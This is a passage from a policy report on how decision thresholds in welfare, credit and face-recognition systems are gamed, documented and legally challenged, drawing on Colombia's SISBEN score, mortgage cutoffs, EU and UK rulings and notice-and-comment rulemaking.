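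Much of the evidence suggests that officials did the cheating. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker handled all the interviews. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. In most cases the recorded answers produced the recorded score, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score.

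Politicians also had a motive. The jump was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close, but only in the six months before a mayoral election. Before officials had the formula, they scheduled more interviews ahead of elections, because many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They accept that the changes might have done some good if those people really were poor, though the country would then have needed a better score.

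Applicants cheated too. There were stories of families who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. *SISBEN as a grouping mechanism within subsidized health system in Colombia* found that better-off households gained more than poorer ones from answering strategically.

### Less checking above a credit score of 620

An institution can respond to a cutoff without anyone falsifying data. American mortgage lenders use the FICO credit score, which mostly runs from 500 to 800 and is higher for safer borrowers. Lenders can also sell their loans to investors, who bundle them into securities. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored at least 620. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower's income is stable.

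A study of more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 found that, among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, investors held more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point when the average default rate was 5%, even though they should have been slightly safer. Borrowers probably did not cause this by gaming their scores, since raising a score takes three to six months.

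Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, gave a different explanation. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages, told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae, the other, set similar rules, and both built them into software that most lenders used. Lenders could still sell loans below 620 but had to check them more carefully first.

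A calculation shows why a lender might want such a rule. Suppose a detailed check costs $1,000 and catches half of the borrowers who would default, each of whom would cost the lender $50,000. The check is worthwhile only if the chance of default is above 4%. If 1,000 applicants each have a 4.1% chance of default, the lender checks them all, rejects about 20 and makes 980 loans, of which about 2.1% default. If they each have a 3.9% chance, the lender checks none of them and makes 1,000 loans, of which 3.9% default. The safer group's loans default at almost twice the rate, even though the lender has acted sensibly and might have kept every loan.

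Using data that included loans the lenders had kept, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not. Keys and his co-authors replied that this data mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The jump in defaults also appeared in loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. In one lender's data, which Keys and his co-authors had used, the share sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620 while the default rate rose by about ten. The rise in sales seems too small to have caused the rise in defaults.

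Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the jump at 620. Their evidence shows that the jump is poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, though selling loans may still have done so. Neither side disputes that lenders checked borrowers less carefully just above 620, or that more of those loans went bad than loans just below it. A benefits office that investigates every claim scoring 0.4 or higher and pays the rest unchecked should expect something similar just below its cutoff.

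### Raising the cutoff to allow for gaming

A decision-maker who expects people to game a cutoff can move it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and applicants then change their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker wants the rule that will most often be right about the applicants as they were before the change.

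Their example starts from the finding that children with many books at home do well at school. A school could choose pupils by the number of books, but parents could then buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books are suitable and the rest are not, that there are ten families at each number of books, and that every family would buy up to 50 books to get a place. The school's choice of cutoff then has these effects.

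| | Cutoff of 100 books | Cutoff of 150 books |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable children admitted | 500 | 0 |
| Suitable children whose families must buy books | 0 | 500 |
| Books those families buy | 0 | 12,750 |

The higher cutoff makes every decision correct, but only because 500 families with suitable children buy about 25 useless books each. A family with 120 books that refuses to buy any more loses its place. If poorer families could afford only 20 extra books each, the school would reject every suitable child from a poorer home with 100 to 129 books and accept similar children from richer homes. The decision-maker's payoff in Hardt and colleagues' model counts only correct decisions, so none of this counts against the higher cutoff.

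Researchers proved that a decision-maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming it is of certain kinds, including the cost of buying books. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), the best rule in that case is always a threshold. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally hard. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers had estimated the spammers' costs imperfectly.

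All this assumes that changing the data never makes an applicant more suitable. If the children read the extra books and learned from them, some of the 500 unsuitable children would become suitable, and a cutoff of 150 would keep them out for no reason. Applicants who trained for SEPTA's 1.5-mile run did get fitter. A borrower who pays every bill on time for six months raises their credit score and may well have become a safer borrower too. An organisation that wants to publish its rule therefore has a reason to use facts that people can change only by improving what it cares about. Such facts may predict less well than the number of books, though.

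### Random checks

An office can also leave the cutoff where it is and check some of what people tell it. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) worked out how many claims of each kind to check when people will lie if they gain by it. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot afford to verify every applicant's savings.

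In the model, a false claim is worth the payment minus the chance of a check times the penalty. Suppose a benefit has three rates, $300, $600 and $900, and the penalty for a false claim is $2,500. If the office checks 20% of claims for the two higher rates, a false claim for $900 is worth $900 − 0.2 × $2,500, or $400 on average, and a false claim for $600 is worth $100. People entitled to $300 will therefore claim $900, while people entitled to $600 will tell the truth. In general, people in the model who are entitled to less than some amount all make whichever false claim is worth most, and people entitled to more are honest.

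To make everyone honest, the office has to check just over 24% of claims for $900 and just over 12% of claims for $600. It can announce these rates without weakening them, because they make lying unprofitable even for people who know them. Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, an office gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting the rates. Because each check costs money, the office's best policy is sometimes to tolerate some lying.

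They proved that a higher penalty can only help the office and the public. With a penalty of $5,000, the office in the example could halve its checks. But they assumed that nobody makes an honest mistake and that every check reaches the right answer. Robodebt and MiDAS penalised people who had told the truth, and a higher penalty would have hurt those people more.

Checks must also cover the people who change the data. In Colombia, an interviewer could have revisited a random sample of the 45,000 people who supposedly gave the same answers, but the local officials who benefited from the false answers would have been the wrong people to choose the sample or make the visits. Camacho and Conover found somewhat smaller jumps in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which suggests that outside scrutiny discouraged some cheating.

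### Several measures and gradual consequences

A cutoff is easier to game when it depends on one number. In November 2025 Fannie Mae stopped requiring a minimum credit score of 620 for new loans assessed by its software. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) say that a minimum standard based on several credit risk factors would replace it, and that its guide for lenders lists the factors. A borrower at 619 no longer fails for being one point short. There is still a cutoff, but it is harder to aim for. But using more measures does not help much if one person can enter all of them. Colombia's score used about 24 questions, and officials found combinations of answers that produced a qualifying score.

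Another remedy is to make less depend on the cutoff. Suppose a subsidy is worth $1,000 to everyone who scores 47 or less and nothing to anyone else, and that lowering a score costs an applicant $200 a point. Anyone up to four points above the cutoff gains by cheating. If the subsidy instead falls by $100 a point, from $1,000 at 42 to nothing at 52, nobody gains by cheating, because lowering a score by a point costs $200 and brings in at most $100.

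The gradual version works here because each extra point of cheating is harder. An official at a keyboard can change a 60 to a 31 as easily as a 48 to a 47, and would still deliver the full $1,000. Some decisions also can't have gradual consequences, since police cannot partly arrest someone. But checks can often be made gradual. A lender could briefly review a random share of borrowers above 620, so that a score of 621 would not guarantee avoiding review.

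### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Colombia replaced its survey in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. *SISBEN as a grouping mechanism within subsidized health system in Colombia* reports preliminary evidence from 2007 that the new system directed health insurance to the poor more accurately. The questionnaire had also changed, so secrecy may not explain the improvement. Nor did secrecy stop all cheating, since Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulating the new survey.

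Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Someone who can submit test cases with any whole-number score from 1 to 100 can find the cutoff in at most seven tries by halving the range each time. Secrecy may hide the rule best from the people least likely to abuse it, because a fraud ring can run this search with invented applicants, while a family that applies once cannot.

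The Colombian evidence also gives only limited support for secrecy. The jump followed the release of the formula to local officials, who could alter the records. Hiding the formula from them might have prevented much of the cheating, but the evidence doesn't show that telling families how their scores worked would have caused the same damage.

Much now depends on a formula that those families cannot see. By 2020, 18 national programmes used the score, according to *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a report for the Colombian digital rights group Karisma. The fourth version of the system added a prediction of how much a person can earn. When Karisma asked how the prediction worked, the planning department refused to explain, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their data and endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". The department had also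 compared the survey with pension and health records and marked 653,000 cases for verification. Some people refused interviews because they feared their score would change.

A family that knows a programme's cutoff but not its formula can see that it missed by one point, but not whether the cause was a wrong answer about the number of rooms in its home or an income the software wrongly assigned to it. The department has reason to worry about fraud, but it also planned to check people's answers against at least 34 databases, and the better those checks work, the less it needs to hide the formula.

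Keeping a rule secret is easier to defend when honest people can follow it without knowing it. A shopkeeper who deposits the day's takings loses little by not knowing which deposit patterns trigger a bank's fraud alert, at least until the bank wrongly freezes the account. But someone deciding whether to apply for health insurance or appeal a refusal needs to know the criteria. A welfare agency could publish its eligibility formula and cutoff, show each family the answers it has on file, and keep secret only which families it will visit next.

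## Where are threshold choices recorded, and who can challenge them?

Suppose the benefits office sets its threshold at 0.4 and holds a claimant's payment because her claim scored 0.41. She can challenge the result by showing that the office misread her data, for instance because the two other claimants who use her bank account are her elderly parents. She can also challenge the threshold by arguing that it stops too many honest people. To make that argument, she needs to know the threshold and the errors the office expected when it chose it.

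A usable record of that choice fits on one page. For the office's 1,000 claims it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 0.4, on version 3 of the model |
| Date | In force from 1 March |
| Approver | The head of payments, by name |
| Alternatives considered | 0.8 and 0.1 |
| Expected errors per 1,000 claims | At 0.4, 40 honest claims held and 40 frauds missed. At 0.8, 10 and 60. At 0.1, 220 and 20. |
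| Trigger for review | A new model version, precision below 50%, or fraud in more than 6% of a random sample of unflagged claims |

The rejected alternatives are probably the most useful entry for a critic, because they show which other mixes of errors the office could have chosen. The date and the model version link each held payment to the setting that caused it.

### What the standard documents ask for

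Several governments and developers already publish or require documents about automated systems. Few of these documents have a place for the threshold.

| Document | Who writes it | Place for a threshold | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | Yes, with the reason | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Canadian impact assessment | Federal department | No | Anyone |
| UK transparency record | Government body | No | Anyone |
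| Dutch register entry | Government body | No | Anyone |
| EU technical documentation | Provider | Only under broader headings | Regulators |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Organisation using the system | No | Regulators, with at most a summary for the public |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page summary with each model. The summary would state any decision thresholds and why the developer chose them, and a digital version would ideally have a slider that shows how performance changes with the threshold. Developers would also list every error rate and explain which they had prioritised. In the paper's example, people who run a surveillance system may care most about misses, while the people it watches may care most about false positives.

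*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) includes two sample cards, only one of which gives a threshold. The card for a smile detector uses 0.5, where all its error rates are between 4% and 14%. The card for a classifier of toxic comments reports a version of the AUC instead. Websites that used this classifier could choose their own thresholds, so its developer had no single one to report. This is a limit of model cards in general, because the developer often writes the card before any customer has set a threshold. A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), meant for a language model to fill in, still includes decision thresholds "and their rationale". A language model may find a threshold in the code, but it can't recover the rationale if nobody recorded it.

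Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions, and they must publish the results. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it, but none asks for a threshold. The closest question, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), asks how serious it could be if the system wrongfully included or overlooked people. The department gives one rating for both errors, so it doesn't have to say which is worse.

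Other questions cover who configured the system, whether the department logs changes to the model, and whether its records identify the software version and the authorised decision-maker for each decision. A department that keeps all these records may well have a threshold's whole history in its files, but the public sees only its answers to the questions.

The Canadian tool also has its own cutoffs. It gives each project up to 169 points for risk, and a project with 90 points (53%) is at Level III, or high impact. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the first score. The project then drops to 45% and Level II, which can mean lighter requirements. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk is scored as low. One published set of the Government of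 Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows a system with 30 points, which puts it at Level I, where a system needs no peer review and can make decisions without direct human involvement.

In Britain, central government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Dutch public bodies describe their systems in a national algorithm register, which opened in December 2022. Both templates cover a system's purpose, its data and the role of staff, and the British one also covers performance and appeals. But neither has a separate field for the threshold, so readers learn it only if an official mentions it.

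### The two European documents

The EU's AI Act requires two documents for the uses it classes as high-risk, which include hiring, credit scoring and much of policing and welfare. One is the technical documentation, written by the provider, which is usually the company that built the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its required contents, including the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimise, its accuracy for specific groups, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. *Annex IV* doesn't use the word "threshold", but a conscientious provider would record one under these headings. The provider must also explain the trade-offs it made in choosing technical ways to comply with the Act, but these need not include the trade-off between false positives and misses.

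The organisation that uses the system often picks the threshold, and some of these organisations must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment describes whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it might do them, how staff will oversee it, and how people can complain. The organisation does not have to state its threshold or estimate how many errors of each kind the system will make. It must update the assessment if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed, but the threshold is not one of those elements.

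The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants is therefore exempt. A bank's fraud filter generally requires neither document, because the Act excludes the detection of financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the original date for the first group as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but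 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act has no explicit rule on whether moving a threshold is a significant design change, so a company that wanted to keep its exemption would have reason to argue that it isn't.

### A log that prints the threshold

The Home Office's log of live face recognition at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists the threshold of 0.64 next to the number of faces detected and the number of alerts. The 18 entries from November 2025 to February 2026 total 10,264 faces and two alerts, both correct.

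Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) explains why the threshold was set at 0.64. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the software at 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and found no false matches at 0.64 or above. The policy also sets a ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces. It names the senior official responsible, who endorsed the ceiling, and lists who produced each version of the document and when. Together, the log and the policy cover most of the items in the benefits office's record.

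The main gap in the record is the number of wanted people the cameras miss. The policy gives the laboratory's detection rate at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.64, where it can only be the same or lower. Staff can measure the detection rate by adding volunteers to a special watchlist and having them walk past the camera. Immigration Enforcement says it does this regularly, but the log has no column for the results. A reader can't tell whether only two wanted people came through Holyhead or the cameras missed several more.

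The ceiling also does little to justify the threshold. It would have allowed ten false alerts among the 10,264 faces, and in the laboratory's test the false alert rate at 0.60 was well below the ceiling. Someone who wanted a threshold of 0.60, to catch more of the people on the list, could point out that the policy's limit permits it.

The log has some minor faults. Its last update is given as 9 January 2026, but the entries run to 26 February. Two of the February entries record an intervention and an arrest or other disposal but no alert, and this is not explained. The first version, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), has separate headings for correct and incorrect alerts, but many of the sub-headings in the updated version read "Not set". A lawyer would have to clear up these points before using the log as evidence.

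Police forces publish similar registers that omit the threshold. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* and Surrey Police's *Live Facial Recognition* both list the size of the watchlist and the numbers of alerts and faces seen. The first five entries in the Manchester register cover 49,735 faces and 14 alerts, all correct. This may mean that the software works very well, or that a strict threshold excluded the wrong matches along with many right ones. If the force changed its threshold next month, readers would see only a change in the number of alerts.

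### Challenging the setting

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over its live face recognition. He complained that the system had scanned his face as he passed, not that it had wrongly matched him. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the system unlawful. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. British equality law also required the force, as a public body, to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so. It had looked at the sex and ethnicity of people who set off alerts, but it had deleted the data on everybody else, so it could not work out false positive rates for each group.

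The court objected to police discretion over people and places, but its ruling did not extend to the threshold. According to the judgment, a supplier usually suggests a threshold and the police can change it. A force could therefore satisfy the court with strict rules for its watchlists and still leave the threshold to whoever operates the software.

The equality duty goes further, because a force can't test for bias without choosing which thresholds to test at. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later arranged the laboratory test that Immigration Enforcement cites in support of a threshold of 0.64. The lawsuit therefore probably helped produce one of the few published reasons for a police threshold, though it didn't require the police to publish one.

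Bridges also argued, unsuccessfully, that the scanning was disproportionate and that the court should consider its effect on everyone who walked past. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and said that a very slight impact does not count for more because other people experience it too. This matters for any system of this size because the argument against a threshold is often that a small harm reaches a great many people, as when a bank delays 9,990 honest payments a month and each customer may have little to complain about.

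The EU's Court of Justice gave more weight to total numbers in a June 2022 ruling on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, governments check passengers' booking data against police databases and against criteria set in advance, such as patterns typical of drug smuggling. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The court noted that when officials reviewed the people identified by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were wrong matches, which means the checks had a precision of at most 17%.

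The court still upheld the directive, partly because officials must review each match individually, but it interpreted the directive strictly. Authorities must use specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory criteria, consider facts in a passenger's favour as well as those against, and review the criteria regularly. They may not use machine learning that changes the criteria or their weights without human review. The same reasoning might rule out software that moves a cutoff by itself every month.

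The authorities must also tell passengers enough about how the criteria work for them to decide whether to sue, but need not reveal the criteria at that stage. Once a case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger, unless this would threaten state security. Someone who sues over one wrong match can therefore have the setting behind it examined. However, the court set no maximum rate of wrong matches. It upheld the system knowing that five out of six matches were wrong, so a passenger who proves that rate shows the judges nothing new.

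### Challenging one result

Two later rulings from the same court concern credit scores, and both mainly help people contest their own results. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, said that it made no such decisions, because it only supplied scores and the banks decided on the loans. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it. When the law allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or the applicant's consent, the applicant can contest it and ask for a person to review it.

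The SCHUFA ruling barely addresses the threshold, which the bank sets. If the agency has recorded a debt that the applicant never owed, correcting it will raise the score. But if an applicant's score is correct and falls just below the bank's threshold, the agency has nothing to correct. Under the ruling, the safeguards should include sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors, and a regulator could use these standards to examine the scoring as a whole.

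In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. The agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

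An explanation of this kind shows someone which side of the threshold they would have been on with different facts. The benefits office could tell its claimant that without the shared bank account her claim would have scored 0.3 and the office would have paid it. She can then explain about her parents and probably get her money. But the explanation doesn't include the facts she needs to challenge the threshold, which are that 40 of the 100 claimants whose payments the office held were honest and that the office could have chosen 0.8.

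### Group claims and regulators

Organisations can challenge a system in court even if the people it flagged don't know why. In February 2020 a coalition of Dutch civil society organisations and a trade union won a case in The Hague over SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to find people at high risk of welfare fraud. The government had refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because it was too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. The claimants didn't have to show that the threshold was wrong, and the secrecy that prevented them from doing so counted against the government.

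In the EU, approved consumer organisations can also bring collective actions against companies. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws they can enforce this way, and under the 2026 amendments it applies from 27 July 2026. The organisations can't yet enforce the duties on high-risk systems, because those duties do not begin until December 2027. Collective actions will also be more useful against lenders than against police forces or welfare offices, because they protect consumers.

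Regulators can demand documents that a claimant would never see. Under a change made by the European Parliament and Council, national equality bodies and similar authorities now ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, for the documents the Act requires. That authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. For systems it supervises directly, the European Commission's AI Office can order a company to give it access, explain how the system works and preserve its data.

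These powers work only if someone has written the threshold down and the regulator knows there is a reason to ask. Britain's data protection regulator did not know for more than a year that it had reason to ask about the national police face search. A person can prompt a regulator by complaining. On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice also decided that national courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, so an authority can't close a case with a brief reply and expect judges to defer to it. British courts don't have to follow any of these EU rulings, which all came after the UK left.

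### The defence of trade secrecy

Companies often refuse to explain their systems, saying that the details are trade secrets. The company that made South Wales Police's software would not reveal enough for anyone to test it for bias. The Court of Appeal called this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty to check. A public body can avoid the problem by making access for testing a condition of the purchase. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to ask their lawyers whether a supplier's trade secrets would limit the department's ability to test a system.

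In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. Someone independent of the company therefore sees the formula even if the applicant never does.

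Secrecy is harder to justify for a threshold than for a model. In many systems the customer chooses the threshold, so it isn't the supplier's secret, and nobody can work out from the figure 0.64 how the software compares faces. A lender has a stronger case for secrecy, because its cutoff reflects its funding costs and the profit it wants, which would interest its competitors. A public body has no competitors, but it may fear that people will game a published cutoff. The benefits office could meet that concern by keeping its 0.4 cutoff secret and publishing the errors it expects, which are 40 honest claims held and 40 frauds missed in every 1,000. Those figures would be far more useful to critics than to people trying to cheat.

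## Should thresholds be set by public rulemaking?

A claimant who learns that the benefits office expects to hold 40 honest claims in every 1,000 can object only after the office has chosen that figure. Public rulemaking would let her object beforehand. The usual American procedure is notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most federal rules that bind the public. The agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may comment, and the agency publishes the final version with its reasons. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

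The benefits office would publish its proposed threshold of 0.4 and the errors it expects at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. A claimants' group might argue for 0.8, which would hold fewer honest claims, and a taxpayers' group for 0.1, which would miss fewer frauds. The office could still choose 0.4, but it would have to explain why.

### Is a threshold a rule?

The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures. It also exempts policy statements, which announce how an agency plans to use its discretion without binding it. An agency could therefore argue that its threshold is exempt because it only tells staff which cases to look at. American courts dealt with similar arguments about numbers and formulas long before agencies used machine learning.

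*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) concerned an FDA threshold of 20 parts per billion for a mould toxin in corn, above which the agency would consider taking action. The FDA called the threshold a guide to its own enforcement. A federal appeals court held that the agency had in practice bound itself to the threshold and should have set it through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The FDA then declared that such levels were not binding and continued to use them.

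In 1984 a court held that a formula for choosing which workplaces to inspect was exempt from public rulemaking, because it did not change what employers had to do. In 1999 another court struck down a plan to inspect thousands of dangerous workplaces, because employers could avoid most of the risk of inspection by adopting safety programmes stricter than the law required. On this reasoning, a threshold that only puts claims on an investigator's list is probably exempt. A threshold is harder to describe as internal guidance if the software stops payments whenever a score reaches it.

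In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron gives a further reason to treat such a threshold as a rule. Agencies can issue a policy statement without public comment because officials remain free to depart from it, but software applies it to everyone. Citron therefore suggests that agencies consider automating only policies that have been through rulemaking. This restriction would rule out most of the thresholds in this report, including many that do little harm.

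Courts have already blocked one algorithm because the state did not give proper notice of it. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to set the hours of home care that disabled people received, and many lost hours. The state had published a notice of the new rules, but the notice did not explain that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and a trial judge invalidated the rule the following year.

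### The case for public rulemaking

Citron wrote mainly about software that applied fixed eligibility rules. Programmers often changed those rules by accident when they turned them into code. In Florida, for instance, a petition complained that the state's online application prevented relatives caring for children from applying for cash benefits, a change that had not gone through rulemaking. Neither the public nor the officials responsible to elected politicians could see the new rule.

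A lawyer can compare a mistranslated rule with the original, but no statute or regulation specifies how sure the benefits office must be before it holds a payment. Whoever sets the threshold at 0.4 is therefore deciding a question that the law leaves open.

Often that person works for a supplier. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that governments make policy when they buy machine-learning systems but follow procedures designed for buying equipment. A purchasing office compares prices and specifications, but it doesn't usually ask the public how many false positives are acceptable or record why it accepted the supplier's default. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to recognise which design choices are policy, bring in their own technical experts, and make those choices in a way that outsiders can see and contest. Amazon's 80%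 default for face matching is an example of the kind of choice they mean.

Rulemaking is only one way to do this. Citron also proposes testing systems before launch on unusual cases submitted by officials and interested groups, and creating review boards through which the public could comment on a system's design. Her model for the boards is Denver's Welfare Reform Board, whose members included business representatives, service providers and welfare recipients. A recipient on such a board might have asked what happens to a claimant who shares a bank account with her elderly parents. Testing can show who gets flagged, but someone still has to decide whether flagging 40 honest claims in 1,000 is too many.

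### The case against

Rulemaking is slow. The US Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. Those rules were complicated, and a rule that sets a single number might be quicker, but populations can change within weeks. If fraud fell from 10% to 2% and the benefits office had to keep its threshold at 0.4 until it had a new rule, it would hold 327 more honest claims and catch 40 more frauds in every 10,000 claims than if it had kept to its original exchange rate.

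People may also game a published cutoff, as officials did with Colombia's poverty score. But the office can ask for comments on the errors it expects without revealing the cutoff.

The technical difficulty of commenting on a threshold is real but easy to exaggerate. Commenters don't need to understand a neural network to have a view on 40 held claims and 40 missed frauds, and groups that want to examine the code can hire experts. Commenters are more likely to overlook the definitions behind the numbers, such as whether misunderstanding a form counts as fraud.

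Unequal influence is a more serious objection. Citron acknowledges that critics had long accused organised interests of capturing agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined about 1,700 comments on 40 federal rules. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of them, and agencies tended to change the rules in the direction business wanted. A bank that objects to the cost of more investigators knows what it stands to lose, but the people a threshold harms are unusually hard to organise because an honest claimant doesn't know in advance that she will be wrongly flagged.

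### When patients helped to choose

The best-documented attempt to set such a policy in public is the American transplant system's revision of its rules for ranking patients for kidneys from deceased donors. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the process, which took about ten years. A committee that included surgeons and patients drafted the plans, and other patients spoke at public meetings.

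An early plan for allocating donor kidneys would have ranked patients largely by the years of life they could expect to gain from a transplant. Many people objected because it would have increased the total years gained at the expense of older patients. A 2011 plan would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this might be illegal age discrimination. The policy that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest with a transplant, and gives waiting time more weight in allocating most of the others. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, which helped Black patients, whose doctors often referred them late for transplants.

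Robinson emphasises that independent analysts forecast who would gain and lose under each plan, and checked the results afterwards. Participants could therefore argue about consequences without having to understand the formula. But the process took ten years, a long time for people who need a kidney, and the patients who could travel to meetings were not typical of those on the waiting list.

Public scrutiny of the policy also failed to catch a bias in one of its scores. Patients who are not on dialysis start to earn waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. That threshold was public, but doctors and laboratories had separately chosen the formula for the estimate, and a common one multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose blood test would otherwise have given 18 scored nearly 21, and had to get sicker before earning waiting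 time. The transplant network banned such formulas in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct past waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to the Associated Press.

### Panels, prisons and courts

Examination boards have a much faster method, called the Angoff procedure. A panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each member estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly, and adds up the chances. If the totals for a 100-question exam average 65, the panel recommends a pass mark of 65. Members usually revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how many candidates would fail.

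Panels can include non-experts. For the American national school tests in 1992, the target was 55% teachers, 15% other educators and 30% members of the public. A review for the National Academies in 1999 called the process fundamentally flawed, partly because the panellists found the estimates so difficult. The method is also based on what a competent candidate can do, and leaves out how bad each error is. The body that receives the recommendation has to consider that separately, for example by lowering the pass mark if wrongly failing a good teacher seems worse than licensing a weak one.

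Public participation can also shape a tool without affecting its cutoff. The First Step Act of 2018 lets many American federal prisoners earn credits towards earlier release by taking part in programmes. A tool called PATTERN rates their risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high, and generally only prisoners in the lowest two categories can use the credits. The Justice Department consulted an outside review committee, held listening sessions and invited public comments in 2019. It then removed two factors from the score, including the prisoner's age at first conviction, which critics had linked to racial disparities.

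The department moved the boundaries between the categories in 2022, after reviewers found errors and racial disparities in the tool. It estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might then qualify as minimum or low risk. The boundaries determine whether prisoners can use the credits they earn, but the department changed them without a notice-and-comment process, so prisoners had no formal say. It did hold one for the rule on how to count a day of credit, which affects how fast prisoners earn credits. The draft of that rule would have required eight hours of activities for each day. Commenters objected, and the final rule dropped the requirement, though a change of president may also have helped.

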